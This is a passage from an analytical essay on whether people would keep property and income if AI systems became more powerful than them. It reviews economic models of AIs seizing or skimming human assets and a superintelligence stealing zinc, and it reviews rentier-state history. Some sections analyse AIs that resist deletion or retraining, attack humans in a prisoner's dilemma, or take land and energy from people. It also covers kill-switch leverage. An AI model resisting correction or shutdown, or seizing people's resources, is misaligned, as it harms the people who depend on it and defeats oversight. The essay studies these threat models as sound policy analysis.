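As an illustration, if L = 3 and d = 0.95, the system would lose 57 by permanently losing people's trust. If people's assets are worth 20 to the system, it holds back only if p, the chance that taking them frightens everyone, is above 0.35. If the assets are worth 2, p only has to be above 0.035. A stronger party gains less by taking small holdings, so people may be safer owning a very small share of a huge economy than a large share of a modest one. The system's patience also matters. At d = 0.8 it would lose only 12 by losing trust, so it would take assets worth 20 even if doing so were certain to frighten everyone.

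The formula does not require the victims to be useful, because L comes from the other parties. The game can therefore protect a family that produces nothing, as long as the other parties think they could be the next victims.

But other owners may not notice a small seizure or think it concerns them. If the assets are worth 2 and the chance of alarming other owners is only 0.02, the expected cost of taking the assets is 1.14, so the system gains by taking them. It could then do the same to the next family.

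The formula also assumes that whoever takes the assets bears the resulting losses. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites the Portuguese Inquisition as an exception. The Inquisition confiscated everything its victims owned and spent the money on finding more victims, many of them rich merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners who had lent to a merchant couldn't recover the debt once he was in prison, and they became reluctant to do business with other Portuguese merchants. As Assadi would expect, the seizures damaged trust, but this harmed the whole country while the Inquisition kept the assets. The king and the nobles could do little to stop it. An agency or company that used AI to seize property might be in the same position as the Inquisition.

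### A superintelligence that wants zinc

Economist Henry Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) looks instead at what the victims can do. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which places no value on human welfare. It needs zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson makes people weaker in each successive version of the model and asks whether the AI would still leave them anything.

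Thompson begins with a government that can punish the AI by fining it or limiting its electricity. Suppose the AI could steal some zinc, which would cost people 10, and that recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost them 4. People will punish the theft, and the AI, foreseeing this, pays the market price instead. If recovery and punishment would cost 15, people will let the theft go, and the AI, foreseeing this, steals the zinc. Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some thefts, as they already tolerate some crime. This is bad for small owners because their holdings, though less tempting to steal, are also the least worth defending.

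In the next version no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move part of their production from one to another. The local AI can steal everything or "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Let S be what it gets in the year it steals everything, s what it gets in each year after people have left, and T what it gets each year from skimming. It skims if:

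d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI skims as long as d is at least 0.5. It never pays for the zinc, because in this model skimming always brings in more than buying. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by taking less. The household from the first section would gain little from such a market, because it would have to leave its house behind if it moved, and the local AI wants people to stay only for what they produce.

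People might also have nowhere to go, because the AIs collude or one of them is far stronger than the rest. For this case, Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 article *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. Olson contrasted roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and robs the same people every year. The stationary bandit gets more by taking a limited, predictable share, because people plant more when they keep part of the harvest. He also gains by driving off other bandits. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he fought.

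The same condition applies to a monopolist AI, except that T is now a tax and s is low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson expects the AI to be patient, because a program with backups has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers propose building AIs that care only about the near future, hoping that these AIs will seek less power. Thompson warns against this because such an AI would behave like a roving bandit if it became powerful anyway.

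A patient monopolist might even grant people formal claims. Thompson suggests that it could bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or due process before it takes anything. It would gain if people who trusted these limits produced enough extra zinc to make up for what it gave away. Rulers have sometimes limited their own powers for this reason. This is probably the best argument in his paper that people could get enforceable rights from a party they can't punish.

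Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that raised their output over the long run. Human owners of unfree workers have often treated them much worse. Windfall Trust cites an estimate by Markevich and Zhuravskaya that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's GDP by nearly 18%. A landlord had little reason to pursue that gain, because he lived off his own estate and couldn't collect a share of everyone else's. Olson's logic applies only to a ruler with an "encompassing interest", his term for a stake in the output of the whole economy. Several AIs or companies that each controlled part of the economy might behave more like the landlords.

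In Thompson's bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same people. It will steal any surplus zinc it finds. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which makes robbing them hardly worth the trouble. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. If buying zinc is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it will pay as long as it values zinc delivered later at least 75% as much as zinc delivered now.

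The idea comes from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa just before colonial rule, where stronger traders paid villagers in advance for goods the villagers had not yet gathered. If the AI is patient, people get the full price. By Thompson's own payoffs, they are then better off than under the monopolist, although he presents their situation as the worse one.

### What people would have to produce

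Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But it can also happen if people produce nothing the AI wants, because every version he considers after the first depends on their output. Rival AIs compete for it, the monopolist taxes it, and the credit buyer pays for it in advance.

Suppose people own things but produce nothing. The AI can still take their assets, so S is positive, but there is no output to tax or skim, so T and s are both zero. The condition for restraint becomes d × S ≥ S, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy, so the AI takes everything however patient it is. Payment in advance doesn't help either, because savings are like the zinc already in the warehouse, and a household living on a house, shares and an annuity has nothing to withhold.

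Even productive people may lose their land. Suppose the people on a piece of land produce 100 × (1 − t) when the tax rate is t, because higher taxes discourage work. The ruler collects 100 × t × (1 − t), which is highest at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and the ruler takes 25. A ruler who could earn more than 25 from the same land without them, perhaps by covering it with solar panels and computers, would take it. If machines would earn 20 there today and their yield grows 10% a year, they pass 25 in the third year. A patient ruler is then more willing than an impatient one to pay to clear the land, because it values the higher income in every later year.

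Something like this happened to working animals. Their owners had good reason to feed them until tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that the number of horses and mules in the United States then fell by more than half.

Thompson argues that comparative advantage would give a superintelligence a reason to want human labour. A party can gain by leaving a task to someone who is worse at it, if its own time is worth more elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI might likewise be better than people at mining zinc and still leave it to them while it designed nanomachines.

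An AI can copy itself, however, so Salib and Goldstein think it will run short of something like computer chips or energy rather than time. If it is short of chips, it can gain by paying people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to stay alive. If it is short of energy, people use up what it lacks, and it has an incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee people enough to live on. Mohseni calculates what an AI that doesn't care about people would give them in exchange for their help. If losing people would reduce its output by 10%, it will never give them more than 10% of all resources. If losing them would not reduce its output at all, it will give them nothing, no matter how rich the world is. The share people need to be as well off as they were without AI depends on how productive AI has made the resources they hold.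 If those resources are 20 times as productive as before, people need 5% of the total. An AI that would lose 10% of its output without people could give them that 5% and still gain, but one that would lose only 3% would not offer it.

An AI with a strong bargaining position may also pay people much less than their help is worth. Competition between AIs would raise the price to the help's full value, but it can't make the help more valuable. Competition between people lowers the price. If an AI can buy the same work from several similar groups, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. The people with leverage are those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group like this stays better off than before AI until the AI needs almost nothing from anyone, while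 everyone else has to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might pollute or cause other damage, and that people could pay it to stop. He is right that an indifferent AI isn't necessarily hostile, and Mohseni agrees that people might keep what they have if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere. But an AI that needs more land or energy has a reason to want people's, and people who produce nothing it wants have little to pay it with.

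### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on an earlier stage, when AIs have goals of their own and are strong enough to fight but not strong enough to be sure of winning. They think today's law makes a fight likely because a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

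The game in *AI Rights for Human Safety* lets each side attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down an AI counts. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

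If the AIs attack, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in either case, and the same is true for the AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't change this, because they already expect people to shut them down.

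Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein think the promise would be too weak. It moves value from humans to AIs without creating any. In their model, AIs will agree to work for people only if they get more than 1,000, and humans will agree only if they keep more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 can cover both, but if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. Humans would also save money by breaking the promise, so the AIs would have good reason to doubt it.

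This argument is about weak AIs facing stronger humans, but it applies equally well to weak humans facing stronger AIs. A universal basic income paid to people whom nobody needs is also a pure transfer from the strong to the weak, and whoever pays it would save money by stopping.

Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that let AIs trade. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court can enforce an agreement to swap computing time for a vaccine. AIs would also need the right to own what they earned and to sue anyone who damaged them or their property. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a successful attack.

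That total leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is too optimistic. If the discount factor d from one trade to the next is 0.95, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 60 today, far below 5,000. Trading beats attacking only if d is above 0.9994. This threshold is easier to meet when trades are frequent. With one trade a day, it means valuing a payoff a year from now at about 80% of the same payoff today, but with one trade a year, almost nobody would be patient enough.

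Even with the new rights, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because either side could be destroyed if it trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while people could still take the AIs' work. Giving up the value of that work would show that people meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the scheme works only if people have something worth buying. Humans could sell AIs land and raw materials, but once they had sold them, peace would depend on the value of human labour. A household could try to keep trading by renting out its land instead, but an AI would need only the land, so seizing it would save the rent. Mohseni objects to the proposal on these grounds, arguing that rights to trade keep the peace only while trading is worth more to an AI than breaking the rules.

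People who produce nothing may still be able to make a fight destructive. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than that. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% and people 4%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave people between 4% and 24%. In a very rich economy, even 4% might provide a good living.

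Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people. The system resembles Trammell and Ho's kill switch, and it is the only source of leverage here that doesn't depend on human work. But the damage it can do has to grow with the economy, because the power to destroy goods worth 10 matters a great deal when total output is 100 and hardly at all when it is 100,000.

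### Promises made under threat

The stronger party could also be a small group of people who own or control the AI. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied an older conflict of this kind in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and a later book. They asked why the rich elites who ruled nineteenth-century European states gave poorer men the vote. When crowds threatened revolution, an elite could have promised them money and kept its power. But once the crowds went home, the elite would have no reason to keep paying. The crowds knew this, so they had little reason to accept the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one will later have a reason to break it, and the other knows that in advance.

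The threat of revolt may not last long. In the model from *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), people join a revolt after their living standards fall sharply, then lose interest as they get used to being poorer. With rates of adjustment taken from research on happiness, the chance for a revolution lasts roughly four to nine years, much shorter than the time a family that can never earn a wage would need an income.

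Payments alone can prevent a revolution if the poor are able to revolt often enough. Suppose a revolution is worth 50 to the poor and the elite can pay them at most 10 a year. The poor can count on the payment only in years when they are able to revolt, which means this year and, with probability q, each later year. With a discount factor of d = 0.95, the payments are worth 10 + 190q, which is more than 50 only if q is above 0.21. If unrest is likely to return at least every four or five years, the elite can therefore prevent a revolution with money. If unrest is rarer than that, the elite can't promise enough money and has to give the poor something that still works when they can't revolt. The vote does this because it lets them influence taxes in those years too.

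Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that a constant threat of revolution can produce welfare payments, while an occasional one produces democracy. They think this helps explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, introduced social insurance in the 1880s but didn't become a full democracy until after the First World War. Britain widened the vote in 1832 after serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he was reforming to prevent a revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen later tested the idea on European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions broke out in nearby countries.

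Once people have the vote, they seem able to get more than an elite would pay out of fear alone. This makes Ova's stronger version of the theory, in which elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires, hard to believe of modern democracies. In 2019 the Gini coefficient for income before taxes and transfers was 0.505 in the United States and 0.512 in Finland, though the similarity partly reflects differences in pensions and employment. After taxes and transfers it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. The threat of revolution was surely not enough greater in Finland to explain why it redistributed so much more.

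But the vote has been hard to take back, partly because abolishing it takes soldiers and officials and might start another revolt. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials and made revolt hopeless, as it would according to the argument about gradual disempowerment, an elite could break its promise to hold elections as easily as its promise to pay. In the example above, q would be zero, and the poor could get at most a single payment of 10 for giving up their last chance to revolt.

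People who foresee this may refuse to let AI development continue. In Mohseni's model, they can halt the development of more capable AI while it still depends on them. They do so if they expect the later deal to leave them worse off than stopping now, even when continuing could have made both sides richer. A binding promise about the later division would avoid that loss, but people would have to secure it while they could still refuse to go on, and it would have to bind a party that may become clever enough to get around its enforcement. This favours claims such as shares in people's own names or control of part of the chip supply over a larger monthly payment, because an elite or an AI would find them harder or more damaging to cancel.

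## Whether human savings would keep their value

Shares in a family's own name protect it only if it owns enough of them and their value keeps up with the rest of the economy. Even if everyone strong enough to take property left it alone, which earlier sections gave reasons to doubt, many families would own too little to live on. Families with savings could still face dilution, in which their share of total wealth shrinks because other wealth grows faster, even though nobody takes anything from them.

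### Who owns what

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the unequal distribution of wealth among Americans today. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stock in 2022, even through a fund or pension account.

The Federal Reserve's newer survey report, *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), puts the median net worth of the poorest quarter of families at $1,700, according to tables quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026). Half of that quarter had at least that much, so at most about one in eight of all families had zero or negative net worth. The correction makes little practical difference, because $1,700 invested at 5% earns $85 a year. The share of families with no stock rose to 44% in the same survey, according to David Beren's *Fewer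 Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026).

The richest 1% of U.S. households held 32.5% of household wealth in the second quarter of 2026 and about 51% of stocks and funds. The poorest half held 2.3% of the wealth. These Federal Reserve estimates appear in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026).

The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Doubling the coefficient gives the average gap between two randomly chosen Americans, as a share of the mean. The average income gap is therefore 84% of mean income, and the average wealth gap is 150% of mean wealth.

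Trammell and Patel roughly estimate the Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded stock, using 2023 data. The richest 1% of households owned 54% of the stock, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6% and the poorest half owned 1%. These shares give a coefficient of 0.90 if ownership is equal within each group, but it isn't, so the true figure is probably higher.

If everyone's wealth were in the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, income would become as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income Gini that Trammell and Patel found for any country in any year is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

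### Why income would follow capital

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose, which spread the gains. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies that found that capital has not replaced labour easily, at least in the United States.

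Full automation would remove this correction. A new robot is useful even if nobody is free to operate it, so owners could keep adding robots without greatly reducing what each one earns. Their share of total income would then approach 100%.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result. Let Q be the economy's total computing power and H the computing power it would take to do the work people do. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, the most that people can earn is:

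labour's share of income = H / (Q + H)

If Q equals H, people earn at most half of all income. If Q then grows a hundredfold, they earn at most 1%, even though nobody's pay has fallen.

Wages stay above zero in Restrepo's model because hiring a person saves scarce computing power. Total wages never fall below their level before AI, since workers could always set up a zone without AI and work as before. But that zone would need land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that his guarantee fails if the AI economy competes for them. Wages and rents combined would still not fall, but tenants, who receive only wages, could end up with less income.

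### Houses, funds and private companies

Savings held in the wrong assets may not keep their value. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house almost uniquely badly suited to benefit from automation, because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy. Billionaires may bid up the finest beaches, but they won't want a million ordinary homes around Kansas City. Most of a house's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. The land itself is often cheap. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

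Shares should do better. A record 33% of American household wealth was in stocks at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). But small savers mostly buy shares in companies that are already public, and young companies often grow fastest while they are private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19% now. Trammell and Patel think the private share rose largely because more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge. Large investors can pay experts to assess the technology, while small investors have to guess and so offer less.

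An index fund, which buys a slice of every listed company, solves only part of this problem. Suppose a family's fund holds 1% of all listed companies, which are worth $100 billion in total. New private firms then grow to be worth another $100 billion and go public. The fund can sell some of its old shares to buy new ones, but it still has $1 billion in a market now worth $200 billion. The family's share of the market has fallen from 1% to 0.5% because the fund could not buy the new firms while they were private.

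AI might narrow the gap between rich and poor savers' returns by making companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap will close, and they don't expect poor savers ever to earn higher returns than rich ones.

In the long run, they expect almost everything to belong to those who start richest, save most and take the right amount of risk. A family living on its savings is badly placed to do any of this. Take an investment that each year either doubles or loses 60%, with equal odds. It gains 20% on average, but a good year and a bad year together turn $100 into $80. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for sizing bets, gives the fastest long-run growth by investing only a third of one's wealth each year and keeping the rest in cash. A good year and a bad year then turn $100 into about $107, or growth of about 3% a year. A family that withdrew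 5% a year for food and bills would still get poorer.

Without wages, children would depend almost entirely on inheritance. Young people now save from their wages, and that is how wealth moves from one generation to the next. In an economy without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents own, how many children they have and how much they pass on, and a family that spent its capital could probably never rebuild it. Wealth is already uneven across age groups. By 2025 US households whose head was at least 75 had become the richest age group, and the youngest households had lost wealth since 2022, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026).

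Poor countries have been catching up by giving underused workers better equipment. If production no longer needs workers, a country's income per person will roughly follow the capital per person it started with. Oil and minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

Trammell and Patel ask only what follows if Piketty's model fits an automated economy. In that model, owners keep what they own. They mention that a robotic army could make a revolt easier to suppress, but only when they discuss whether governments would redistribute wealth. They don't discuss such an army as a threat to the investors who end up with everything.

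### An economy that stops short

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel have jumped to an extreme case. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80% and then stop. For labour's share to reach zero, either people must have no advantage left at any task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever.

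People add to their capital only while the return makes waiting worthwhile. Albrecht assumes that savers want about 3% a year. AI hardware may also lose 30% of its value each year, mostly because the technical progress that lets machines replace people also makes older machines obsolete. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33% of its price every year, no matter how many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks this is a demanding condition.

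Restrepo's model suggests how the condition could be met. In it, each extra unit of computing power adds the same amount to output, so a return that is high enough stays high enough until some other input becomes scarce. This only partly answers Albrecht, because Restrepo assumes that computing power will keep growing and doesn't ask whether savers would pay for it. But the question becomes how long land and energy will remain plentiful, rather than how well machines replace people.

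Whether workers receive a fifth of all income or none matters a great deal to a household with no savings. If they received a fifth and the economy grew tenfold, their total earnings would more than triple. Dilution would then be a problem mainly for people who couldn't find one of the remaining jobs.

Fast obsolescence also affects what a household should own. If a computer loses 30% of its value each year, it is worth less than 3% of its original price after ten years. A family that received its own machines as universal basic capital and spent all the income from them would soon be left with nearly worthless equipment. Shares in a company would be safer, because a company normally sets aside money to replace its machines before it pays dividends.

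Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's main remedy, a progressive worldwide tax on capital. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they will respond to the tax by funding fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. This effect on wages is a good reason for caution while most people still have jobs, but not once wages are close to zero. The tax would still slow growth then, as Trammell and Patel say.

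### Landlords and industrialists

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that people could keep most of the economy even if they owned all of it at the start. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's capital and ran its governments. Within one or two centuries they were minor figures, although they had looked certain to gain most from factories, canals and railways, which needed a great deal of capital.

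Millidge gives several reasons for this. Capital changed form, and owning good farmland did not help anyone choose the right cotton mill to invest in. Landlords knew how much rent a farmer could pay, but they couldn't tell what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the extra income. Owners also have trouble supervising managers who know the business better than they do, and AI managers would be far harder to supervise than human ones.

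Small losses of this kind add up. If newcomers end up with a fraction x of all wealth after each wave of new industries, then after n waves the old owners hold:

(1 − x)ⁿ

If newcomers take 1% of wealth in each wave of growth, existing owners still have 90% of their original share after ten waves. If newcomers take 50%, existing owners have 3% after five. Millidge thinks newcomers take more than half today, and that faster growth would bring the waves closer together.

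But the industrialists could keep what they made. Today's law doesn't let AI systems own anything, so if an AI starts a successful company, the AI's human owners get the profits. Trammell and Patel expect this to favour old fortunes. Founders and early employees now keep part of the gains from fast-growing companies, so some of the biggest new fortunes go to people who weren't already rich. That would end once the entrepreneurs were AIs owned by people. Millidge is thinking of independent AIs that trade and save for themselves. Even these might find it hard to get rich if millions of copies competed for the same work.

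A family with a house and a few shares could end up with a smaller fraction of total wealth in either future, with AIs gaining on it in Millidge's and richer people in Trammell and Patel's.

### What the landowners lost and kept

British history supports Millidge's claim about the size of the change. By Piketty's estimates, farmland fell from well over half of Britain's wealth around 1700 to less than 2% today.

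But the landowners' lead lasted much longer than his comparison suggests. Cotton mills and steam engines spread from the 1770s, yet the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of the richest people in Britain were landowners until about 1880. Farm rents rose for much of that time, even though industry grew faster. Many landowners also had coal under their land or towns expanding onto it, so they shared in the growth without having to choose which factories to invest in.

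The main fall in landowners' wealth began when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from North America. Wheat prices in Britain dropped by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell by roughly a quarter, with much larger falls in some wheat-growing counties. In 1894 Parliament introduced a new tax on estates at death with a top rate of 8%, which it had raised to 40% by 1919 and 80% by 1949. Families sold land to pay their debts and taxes, and in the twentieth century owners demolished more than a thousand country houses.

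The landowners became richer for a hundred years while their share of the economy shrank, so dilution alone didn't ruin them. Then the price of what they sold collapsed, and a Parliament they no longer controlled taxed what was left. Working men had gained the vote in 1867 and 1884, and the House of Lords lost its veto over legislation in 1911. This later decline fits the argument about gradual disempowerment better than it fits a peaceful loss of market share.

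They still kept a good deal of land. In a 2019 book on land ownership, Guy Shrubsole estimated that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30% of England. The Grosvenor family acquired some marshy fields west of London through a marriage in 1677. The fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family still owns a large part of both.

Today's dukes make inherited wealth look more durable than it was, because the example leaves out families that lost their estates. Estates also survived partly because the eldest son usually inherited nearly everything. His younger brothers earned a living in the army, the church or the law, which they could not have done in an economy without jobs.

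Many landowners also couldn't easily switch to better investments. Family settlements often prevented the current holder from selling the estate, so that he couldn't gamble it away. The Settled Land Act made sales much easier in 1882, when farm prices were already falling. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, and some plans for universal basic capital would forbid people to sell their shares. Either arrangement could also leave a family stuck with a poor investment, unless someone had the power to exchange it.

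Owners might have far less warning of economic change if AI speeds up growth. An economy growing 2% a year takes a century to become about seven times larger, while one growing 30% a year takes seven and a half years.

### Richer with a smaller share

Suppose that, after inflation, a family's assets grow 10% a year and the whole economy grows 30%. After 20 years the family's assets are 6.7 times as large (1.1²⁰), but the economy is 190 times as large (1.3²⁰). The family's share of the economy has fallen to 3.5% of what it was at the start.

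Such a large gap can arise without bad luck. In an economy growing that fast, a good mix of investments might well earn 30%, but a house or a savings account might not, and a family without wages also has to spend. The table shows results after 20 years for different combinations of returns and spending, with annual spending as a percentage of the family's wealth.

| Return | Spending | Family's wealth, compared with the start | Portion of its original share it still has |
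|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 190 times | 100% |
| 30% | 5% | 87 times | 46% |
| 10% | None | 6.7 times | 3.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.7 times | 1.4% |
| 10% | 10% | The same | 0.5% |

None of these families has become poorer. If robots make food, clothes and medicine cheap, even the last family lives better than before, and it may not care that its share has fallen by 99.5%.

Land and energy could change that. Suppose a family that rents its home has an income of 100 and spends 20 of it on rent and power. Its income grows 10% a year, but rent and power rise with the economy, at 30%. By the tenth year, they use up its entire income. After 20 years, the same home and power cost 3,800, and the family's income is 673, so it couldn't afford them even if everything else were free. The family could cover the bill throughout the 20 years only if rent and power rose by less than about 19% a year.

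Trammell and Patel don't expect a squeeze like this soon. The share of income that goes to natural resources is low and shows few signs of rising, although it is much higher if city land is counted. They think it will presumably approach 100% only when robot factories and solar panels fill the world, which may be a long way off. Unfortunately, people's share would then shrink while land was still cheap, leaving them very little to buy it with once it became scarce.

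A family could prepare by buying land early. A plot whose price rises as fast as the economy keeps its value relative to the economy, so the 400 acres in Montana might eventually be a much better investment than the house. The family would still need cash to pay the property tax while it waited, and a family that rents and has $1,700 in savings can't buy land.

### Whether a smaller share is a disaster

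Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Assadi works, thinks people worry too much about their share. He distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind, in which people's share of wealth, power and prestige declines but nobody attacks them, steals from them or takes away their legal rights. He draws a more optimistic conclusion from Millidge's comparison. Most industrial wealth was new and did not come at the aristocrats' expense. Some aristocrats invested in industry and did very well, and many who didn't still lived comfortably.

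Millidge agrees with much of this. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a house in the country today than a powerful lord several centuries ago, and he expects living standards to rise for a long time while people's share of the economy falls. But he wants to prevent independent AI populations from emerging, because people would lose control of the future to them. Barnett wants to give sophisticated AIs legal freedom, partly because he thinks they would have less reason to fight if they could get what they want lawfully.

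Barnett also makes a moral argument. People accept that children will grow up, become independent and take over from their parents. If an AI had the kind of mind that entitles a person to freedom, he sees no good reason to deny it the same chance just because it isn't biological. That would be a reason to think AIs deserve a share of the economy, but people's remaining share might still be too small to pay for a household's heating.

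Barnett's case is weak where it relies on the word "peaceful". He excludes a future in which AIs steal people's wealth and leave them impoverished, but in the example above the machines stole nothing and legally paid more for land and power. If that counts as peaceful, a peaceful future can include severe poverty. If it doesn't, someone has to prevent it, presumably by taxing AIs or limiting what they can buy, and people would have to get those rules passed while their wealth and influence were declining.

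Barnett has also argued that AI could push wages below what a person needs to survive. He was still optimistic, because he expected people to live on investments, government welfare and charity. His comparison with the aristocracy is less useful for families without investments, because every aristocrat in it began with an estate. A family with no savings gains nothing when asset prices rise sevenfold, even if its property rights are fully respected, and would need public payments or a grant of capital once its wages stopped.

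## How states that live on rents treat their citizens

A few states already support their citizens with income the citizens do little to produce. Oil has long paid for most of Kuwait's government spending, and foreigners do most of the country's work. People who worry that AI would make governments indifferent to their citizens often cite such states. But people's claims vary widely across oil states, which include both Norway and Equatorial Guinea.

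### A state that can skip the bargain

In economics, "rent" is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, defined a rentier state as one that regularly receives large rents from abroad. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987), a book mostly about Arab countries. As a rough cutoff, Luciani suggested that a state is rentier if more than 40% of its revenue comes from oil or other foreign sources and its spending makes up a large part of the economy.

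The theory starts from how hard it is to tax people. A government has to find out what they earn and get them to pay without too much resistance. European kings called parliaments partly because they needed consent to new taxes. A government that sells oil can raise money without that consent. It can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and free services, so people have less to complain about, and it can pay for plenty of police to control those who still protest.

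Drago and Laine's intelligence curse is gloomier than rentier theory, because in it the state stops spending on people it doesn't need. In rentier theory, the ruler keeps spending to keep people quiet, and may spend lavishly, but citizens lose the power to insist on it. In the terms of the first section, they could live very comfortably on informal access.

### Oil and democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross tested part of the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion. He estimated that oil lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale if the country was as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria. In *The Oil Curse* (2012) he argued that the gap between oil states and others had opened only since about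 1980.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data back to 1800. It found no general tendency for resource income to make a country less democratic. Of the 53 resource-reliant countries it examined individually, eight showed that pattern, 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed neither.

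Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that no country produced $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, so for much of the long record there was little oil income to study. Foreign companies also kept a large part of the profit until the 1970s. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

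Rates of democratization diverged at about the same time. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so more than twice as often as countries with it. The difference is fivefold if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers.

Andersen and Ross also think Haber and Menaldo were wrong to judge oil's effect on democracy without comparing oil states with other states. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratized much more, so the oil states' gains aren't evidence against a resource curse.

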